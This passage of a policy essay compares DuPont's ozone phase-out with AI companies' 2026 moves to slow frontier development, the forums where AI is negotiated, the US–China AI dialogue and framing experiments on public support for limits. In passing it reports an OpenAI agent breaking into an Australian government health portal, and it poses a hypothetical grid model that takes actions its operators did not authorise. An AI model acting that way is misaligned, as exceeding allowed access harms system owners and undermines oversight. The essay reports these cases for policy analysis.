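DuPont could have tried a national security argument, because military specifications required contractors to use CFC-113, as CPEO complained. But the company argued about jobs, costs and uncertain science, and Maxwell and Briscoe's account of its lobbying includes nothing about national security.

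### How AI companies use national security

AI companies have used competition with China to support different requests. In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that the American lead was narrow, citing DeepSeek's progress. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. Two years earlier, he had suggested a licensing agency to a different Senate committee.

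Companies also used security to justify building more data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. OpenAI said the project would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for years that the United States should sell fewer chips to China. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that there was no reason to give "a giant boost to their AI industry". Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that exports keep other countries dependent on American technology and so protect the American lead. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors but take customers away from Nvidia, so each company's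 security argument suits its business. Amodei may still be right, but the government should check his claim for itself.

The Pentagon also became a direct customer, awarding OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling in July. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing. But a military customer can also object to a company's limits on how its models are used, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

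DuPont made a version of the same argument when it complained that restraint would help its European rivals. But DuPont wanted those rivals to join the treaty and could expect them to, because their governments were already at the negotiations. An AI company that describes its rival as an authoritarian state that must not develop the technology first will find it much harder to say what kind of treaty would satisfy it.

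### What the companies said and did in 2026

In 2026 the same companies began to ask for limits. More than 1,300 employees from every American frontier AI company signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, so the companies could support the letter without committing to one.

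OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. He now proposed three steps:

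1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

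China still featured in Amodei's case for caution. He wanted to slow down without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed to keep China from overtaking the United States, including controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and protection against model theft. He also wanted to stop unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

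Both companies then accepted some delay. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In a statement of 30 November, it described the pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

On the same day, Amodei published a second essay, which Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) covers. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety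 and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. His request is the clearest case of an AI company asking for a law that would limit its own work.

### How much the companies gave up

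Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an early pause in AI research. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |
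| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay looks small because Anthropic's other research can continue during it. If the estimates are roughly right, the legislation Amodei requested would matter far more than the delay that made headlines.

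Outsiders cannot check the delay either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough. But the author accepts that the company did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares nevertheless rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

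### 1986, 1988 or 1975

| Incentive | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the business at stake | About 2% of revenue | Nearly all of it |
| Profit from the old product | Thin since the late 1970s | New models drive growth |
| Substitutes | About five years away, at a much higher price | No safer equivalent |
| Main rivals | European, Japanese and American chemical companies | Each other, other American companies and Chinese laboratories |
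| Pressure from government | An EPA court deadline, then a treaty | A voluntary accord, state laws and proposed bills |
| Liability | Victims could hardly prove who caused the harm | A victim may be able to trace an attack to one model |
| Military demand | Some, mainly for CFC-113 | Contracts and pressure to remove limits |
| Use of a security argument | None in Maxwell and Briscoe's account | A rival state must not build the technology first |

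Most of the 2026 statements resemble DuPont's position in 1986, when it supported limits as long as they applied to everyone. OpenAI's November statement proposed that companies show adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be disadvantaged. DuPont had a similar fear about European producers. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same.

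OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than DuPont in one respect, because each delayed important work without waiting for its rivals, while DuPont gave up no CFC sales on its own in 1986. The delays were temporary, however, and both companies still intend to build stronger models.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made a commitment like DuPont's in 1988. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also said he believes companies can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI likewise wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

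These two promises most closely resemble DuPont's 1975 pledge. DuPont also promised to stop under certain conditions, and it decided for itself whether they had been met. On 4 March 1988 it thought they had not, but 20 days later it acted as if they had. Between those dates, an outside panel published evidence that anyone, including the senators, could compare with the pledge. Neither AI company's promise specifies what evidence would trigger it. Embedded evaluators could help supply such evidence, but only if they were free to publish it.

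Expecting an AI company to act now as DuPont did in 1988 would be unfair. DuPont announced its phase-out six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, when its customers already knew that they would need substitutes. AI companies have no such treaty, and stopping would cost them most of their business, compared with 2% for DuPont. Money alone could therefore explain why they won't stop, so their reluctance does not show that the security argument holds them back.

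Security concerns also contributed to the restraint the AI companies did show. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's passage on the delay, which puts protecting the model's weights first among the delay's purposes. Amodei also wrote there that American companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's fear of theft by a foreign state gives it a reason to wait until it can guard its next model, but its fear of losing the race gives it a reason to train that model now.

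The weight of the China argument depends on the length of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so they have less to copy when American companies release models later. The article concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than many people assume, and that the US government could regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

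Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an agreement between the two countries. Both positions can be right, because competition with China is a poor reason for AI companies to oppose a waiting period of two or three months but a serious reason for them to refuse to stop for years on their own. DuPont never had to consider a comparable rivalry between countries.

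## Where ozone and AI negotiations are held

The United States and China would both have to agree to any long slowdown in AI, and their trade negotiators now run a regular channel for discussing AI. The ozone talks were held under UNEP, a civilian UN body that every government could join. Some people think the venue shapes what governments can agree on, because it determines who takes part and what they can bargain with. Others think powerful governments agree to whatever suits them and use whichever forum is convenient.

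### What UNEP gave the ozone talks

UNEP was the single forum for negotiating the ozone treaty, so a government that disliked the draft had no rival talks to turn to. According to the Stimson Center, Norway hosted a meeting in 1980 at which like-minded countries decided to push for a treaty. A Swedish proposal then led UNEP to set up a working group of legal and technical experts, which began drafting in January 1982.

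The Vienna Convention was a framework treaty that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but it established regular meetings, a secretariat, and a procedure for adding protocols later. Countries that refused limits in 1985 therefore stayed in the talks that produced them in 1987. Company representatives also joined informal workshops before the later rounds, where they were more than observers for the first time, while Tolba privately tried to persuade reluctant delegations.

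UNEP still runs the Ozone Secretariat from Nairobi. The Secretariat collects each country's figures and prepares the yearly meetings of the parties. A committee of ten governments deals with countries that miss their targets. Some countries report their own failures because they can then ask for help and extra time.

The parties can also tighten the limits without a new treaty, through a procedure called adjustment:

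1. The expert panels report on the science and the substitutes.
2. A government proposes a faster schedule for a chemical that the Protocol already covers.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after formal notice, the new schedule binds every party, including any that voted against it.

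Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

Good hosting is not enough to produce agreement. UNEP also hosted the plastic pollution talks that ended without a treaty in August 2025, when oil producers opposed limits on production.

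The history of HFCs, the warming gases that replaced CFCs, is better evidence that the venue matters. HFCs belonged more naturally in the climate talks, which the UN General Assembly had taken over from UNEP in 1990. But IISD recounts that those talks became so politicized that some governments looked to the ozone treaty for progress. In 2016, governments used that treaty to agree on binding HFC cuts for both rich and poor countries, which the climate treaties had never achieved. Largely the same countries took part in both forums, but the ozone forum had a fund, a record of success and a much narrower subject.

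### The AI forums in December 2026

| Forum | Host | Who takes part | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A different government each time | Governments, companies and researchers | Whatever the host chooses | Voluntary declarations and company pledges |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National institutes, with Britain coordinating | Ten founding members, including the US but not China | How to test models | Joint tests and shared methods |
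| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | All 193 member states, with outside groups | Non-military AI | Summaries by its chairs |
| UN Security Council | UN | 15 states, five of them with a veto | International peace and security | Debates and briefings on AI since 2023 |
| Summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) | The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain so far | About 85 governments in 2026 | Military AI | Voluntary declarations |
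| Autonomous-weapons talks | A UN weapons convention, in Geneva | The convention's parties, including the US, China and Russia | Weapons that select and attack targets themselves | Draft elements of an agreement |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments' trade negotiators | The US and China | Risks and benefits of AI, and alerts about incidents | A first session in September 2026 |

The AI summits are the closest thing to a main forum, but they have no permanent secretariat and each host chooses a different focus. Britain concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in Seoul in 2024, France emphasized investment and public benefit in Paris in 2025, and India emphasized development in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. UNEP's negotiators could return to an unfinished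 text after a few months, whereas negotiators at an AI summit usually start a new one.

The great powers' support has also varied from summit to summit. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China then both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and commits them to little.

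The UN handles military and non-military AI separately. The Global Dialogue, like the UN's scientific panel, is limited to non-military AI. The Security Council can take up military AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it in September 2026. Many frontier models have both civilian and military uses, so neither the Dialogue nor the Council can easily deal with them as a whole.

### A channel with two names

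Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the US–China AI dialogue and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men also lead the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of those talks. The Treasury Secretary leads the dialogue for the United States even though an intelligence chief may chair the White House task force on AI.

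Trump and Xi endorsed a dialogue on AI when they met in Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise nearly match, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents and another exchange in November.

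The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term itself matters little, but two governments that cannot agree on it will probably struggle to define an "incident".

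Describing his aims for the dialogue in May, Bessent spoke of a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Washington would welcome all of these steps from Beijing, and none of them requires either country to delay a model.

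### What would set off an alert

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but it is unclear whether it exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026). Five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public statement explains who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

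Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer alerts and would miss a break-in that did no visible damage.

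Triolo added that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no national system, and the Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether to require reporting. According to 陈's report, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been useless for nearly three months, because the US government would have had nothing to report.

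### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in 2023. Diplomats and National Security Council staff led the talks, which covered the technology's risks and how the world should govern it. They announced no agreement, and no second round followed. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

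| Meeting | What came of it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A discussion of risks and governance | Separate summaries |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments published the commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A decision to start a government dialogue | Statements from officials on both sides |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and the incident channel | Two nearly matching texts |
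| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | No written agreement |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one but less certain. After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

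Centrum.cz also asks what counts as human involvement. A commander might have to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The nuclear commitment is no easier to verify, but it concerns one rare decision that presidents already reserve for themselves.

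Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum restrictions on AI, but when a reporter asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). At the regional summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

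The leaders' conversation was separate from the exchange that both governments had promised for November. UDN reported that officials had scheduled the exchange for 27 November, but it is unconfirmed whether they met that day.

### What trade negotiators can and cannot offer

Giving the AI dialogue to trade officials means it could end if the trade truce collapses. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the details of the Beijing summit's results were clear, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The two governments have done nearly the opposite. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China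 Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Bessent's own department helped draft them. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

Trade officials, however, have something to bargain with. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which helped persuade reluctant governments to join. Bessent could in principle offer China access to chips in return for limits that inspectors could check. He has not proposed this, and officials who want to keep China behind would resist it.

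Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, moving the talks to diplomats or generals would change little.

### Security forums and civilian forums

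People who prefer security forums want the states that can restrict AI to negotiate directly. Most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, and direct talks also fit Sears's emphasis on consensus among the great powers. The Security Council can also act quickly and bind all UN members. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered them to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A treaty to the same effect would have taken years to negotiate, and some countries would have stayed out.

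But bringing powerful states to a security forum does not make them accept limits. At the military AI summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of about 85 governments endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. In the autonomous-weapons talks, which began in 2014, decisions require consensus, so any military power can block them. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto limits on itself. States also had to consent to join the Montreal Protocol, but after that a majority of the parties could tighten its reduction schedule.

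Civilian forums have a better record with companies and scientists. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The Bletchley summit led to the international scientific report on AI safety. These forums also give a say to countries that will never build a frontier model but could be harmed by one. But they have not yet produced a binding limit, and the broadest of them, the Global Dialogue, has a mandate only for discussion.

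In the ozone negotiations, UNEP's small meetings of the main producers fed into a full conference. The US–China dialogue could in theory serve the same purpose for AI as those small meetings, but no wider body is set up to receive a draft from it.

### Climate change at the Security Council

In April 2007, Britain took an environmental problem to a security body by holding the Security Council's first debate on climate change. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, said that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on bodies in which every state has a seat.

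Countries still disagree about whether the UN Security Council should deal with climate change. In 2011 the Council issued a cautious statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats to peace. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. It set no limits on emissions, and 113 countries sponsored it. Twelve of the Council's 15 members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it and Russia vetoed it. Russia and India argued that the subject belonged in the UN climate talks.

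Taking climate change to a security body therefore brought no restraint, and the members could not agree to keep discussing it regularly. It also did little harm, since governments still concluded the Paris Agreement in the ordinary climate talks in 2015, eight years after the first Council debate, and militaries did not take over climate policy. The practical gains were small, such as an adviser on environmental security for the UN mission in Somalia.

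AI proposals would face the same vetoes, but the objection that the issue belongs elsewhere would be weaker, because no other UN body has a treaty on frontier AI. The Council would be most likely to agree on an order similar to Resolution 1540 that would require every state to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent says he wants this from China, and the permanent members could vote for it without slowing their own laboratories.

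## What tests of security framing show about support for restraint

An experiment should be able to show whether talk of a rival makes people less willing to accept limits on AI. Researchers can give randomly assigned groups different messages about the same technology and compare how much restraint each group supports. Very few researchers have done this for AI, and hardly any have tested the officials who would have to impose the limits.

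### Three messages about an arms race

The most direct experiment is one from 2018 that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed for GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them down to a sample of 2,000, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

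In the experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and three others were told they would read a short news article. Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The correlations in the table come from GovAI's *Appendix C*.

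| Message | Person quoted | Support for military investment | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Comparison group | −0.06 |
| Invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little change | −0.03 |
| An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | Fell by 27% | −0.12 |
| The same danger of war, and AI should be used for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking | Little change | −0.01 |

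Only the article quoting Musk changed opinion much, and the change was in views on investment, not cooperation. GovAI does not explain whether the 27% is in percentage points or a share of an average score, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hawking's article carried nearly the same warning and had little effect, so the speaker or the exact wording may have mattered as much as the argument.

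The message about staying ahead of China also had little effect. The comparison group had read about an arms race too, so the experiment measured only what the message added to a race frame. It cannot show whether the race frame itself reduces support for restraint, even if the small effect seems to suggest that it does not.

The overall correlation between support for investment and support for cooperation was −0.05, which means the two answers were almost unrelated. The argument against security framing assumes that people see a concession to a rival as a loss for their own side, but in 2018 most Americans had not made that connection.

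The same survey slightly supports the case for involving security agencies. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents' average trust in the military to develop AI in the public interest was 1.56, the same as for university researchers and well above the 1.16 for the civilian government. However, this result doesn't show whether respondents would trust the military to hold AI back.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

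Researchers have tested many messages about AI since then, but few tests compare messages about a dangerous rival with messages about a dangerous technology. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that saying humanity is in danger may be a poor way to win public support for limits, but it does not show how people respond when a speaker names an enemy.

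Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Framing can therefore change what people want governments to do about AI, at least right after they read an account.

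The closest recent test of rivalry is a pilot with 199 Americans that Zhang and Zu presented in 2025 in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. They described a technology, such as an AI chatbot, and varied how advanced it was and which kind of country owned it. Respondents then said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging it by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. For the most advanced technology, average support was 3.5 when Americans owned it and 2.6 when a competitor did. The sample was too small to reliably distinguish the effects of friendly and hostile foreign ownership. Still, the result is consistent with the record of American security law on AI, where the limits that lasted mostly targeted a rival's access.

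An even smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked people what they expect rather than what they want. It recruited 42 people through a channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject. About half first imagined being president and deciding whether to bomb China after it made an AI breakthrough. That group put the chance of a joint pause within 100 years at 19%, against 13% in the other group, and the chance of mutual inspections at 28%, against 23%. But 38% of the group that imagined the crisis also authorized the strike. A vivid crisis may make people expect more cooperation without making them favour it. In a similar test on about 40 Americans, the scenario did not significantly change support for cooperation.

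Focus groups have come closer to testing the argument about China. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to persuade conservatives that AI could be catastrophic. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". The researchers also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people at random, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from that account.

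Some of the conservative men worried that U.S. regulation would leave China unconstrained, and most of those who did supported a binding international agreement. Like DuPont, they wanted limits that also covered their rivals. A few men in a focus group are weak evidence, but they show that people who fear a rival don't necessarily demand faster AI development.

### What climate experiments add

In December 2010, 1,127 Americans each read one of three articles that framed climate change as a matter of national security, health or the environment, and clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, by McCright, Charters and colleagues, summarizes the results. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the reverse. The angriest readers of the security article already dismissed climate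 change. They leaned conservative, and many campaigners had expected a security argument to win them over.

McCright and colleagues then ran their own experiment with Americans recruited online. They tested four arguments for action, based on economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health, alongside a message denying climate change. The four arguments had little to no effect on beliefs. The denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions aggressively, especially among conservatives. Most framing experiments leave out opposing messages, so they probably exaggerate a message's effect in a real debate. Anyone who argues for AI limits on security grounds will likewise have to compete with people who say limits help China.

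Lockwood's 2011 experiment, which McCright and colleagues also review, is the most relevant to AI. It compared an argument about energy security with one about climate change. The security argument raised support for expanding renewable energy, which means building more, but not for energy efficiency regulations, which limit use, or for aid to poorer countries. If AI works the same way, security arguments will raise support for data centres more than for waiting periods.

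These experiments apply only partly to AI. In the climate articles, "national security" meant that climate change itself endangered the country, which is similar to the view that AI itself is the threat. The experiments did not test the effect of naming a rival who would gain from American restraint. Americans had also divided by party on climate change by 2010, while a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that concern about AI was bipartisan. The anger among doubters may therefore not recur with AI.

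### What Americans choose when polls mention China

Polls cannot isolate the effect of a frame, but they show the existing opinions it could draw on. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, of whom 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, so many Americans would hear an appeal to "stay ahead" as a call to catch up.

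In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from general views of China, not from fears about AI. If so, mentioning China appeals to an attitude that evidence about AI will do little to change.

When polls ask voters to choose between limiting AI and staying ahead of China, most choose limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a campaign of artists with a stake in AI rules. In contrast, an older poll by America's New Majority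 Project found that a plurality saw Chinese leadership in AI as a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Its sponsors concluded that the threat of China can weaken support for restrictions, though only a minority in that poll wanted rapid development.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a survey of several countries that people who see AI as risky also prefer safety to innovation. This fits the view that restraint is easier when the technology itself is the threat, although people who already wanted strict rules may be more likely to call AI risky. The survey also shows a difficulty for any treaty, since respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

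### The refusal of autumn 2026

The closest thing to a test outside a survey is how the American government responded when AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR story, reports that Trump largely dismissed the warnings. Clayton told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue" and rejected a pause because other countries were still developing it. In early October he said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Trump argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI.

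Supporters of slowing down had different reasons. The company leaders feared that safety work would not keep up with their models. Lawmakers were under pressure from voters worried about their jobs and social upheaval. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science council, also backed the idea, but as the companies' own choice rather than a government requirement. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

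This episode fits the view that security framing works against restraint about as well as any single case could, because the official who used the security label also gave a rival as his reason not to pause. But the refusal has other possible explanations. Trump had opposed tighter regulation long before Clayton became intelligence chief in July. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership in AI very important. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump and sells the chips that a slowdown would affect. The models are also useful to soldiers and spies, regardless of how Clayton labels them. One episode is not enough to separate these causes. Trump's remark in November that he and Xi favoured some restrictions also shows that his position could shift while the security language stayed the same.

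### Officials are the missing audience

If most voters would accept stricter rules and the president refuses them, surveys of the public measure the wrong audience. The survey of security professionals came closer, but it recorded their opinions without testing how a frame changes them. Claims about officials rest mostly on argument and anecdote. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the link between AI leadership and national security "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington gets it done. Her remark would apply to limits as well as subsidies, so it differs somewhat from the paper's claim that the security link works against regulation. Neither claim comes from an experiment.

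In one experiment that did reach politicians, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Compared with a plain description of the organization, emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% and emails with a story raised it by 34%. Offices engaged equally with economic and ethical framing. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. The experiment did not test a security frame, and it measured engagement with emails rather than votes for limits on AI.

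Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tracked economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in the American debate about AI over time. Public discussion of AI tended to come before federal policymakers' attention to it, but the public influenced their attention to ethics only when it was discussing AI's economic side. This is a reason to doubt that even broad public support for restraint reaches officials in the form in which voters hold it.

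### How to separate framing from military value

A better experiment would describe one AI model to everyone and change two things independently. Suppose the model runs power grids and sometimes takes actions that its operators did not authorize. Half the participants would read that the Pentagon expects a major advantage from it, and half that the Pentagon has no use for it. Each participant would also read one of three statements from the same official:

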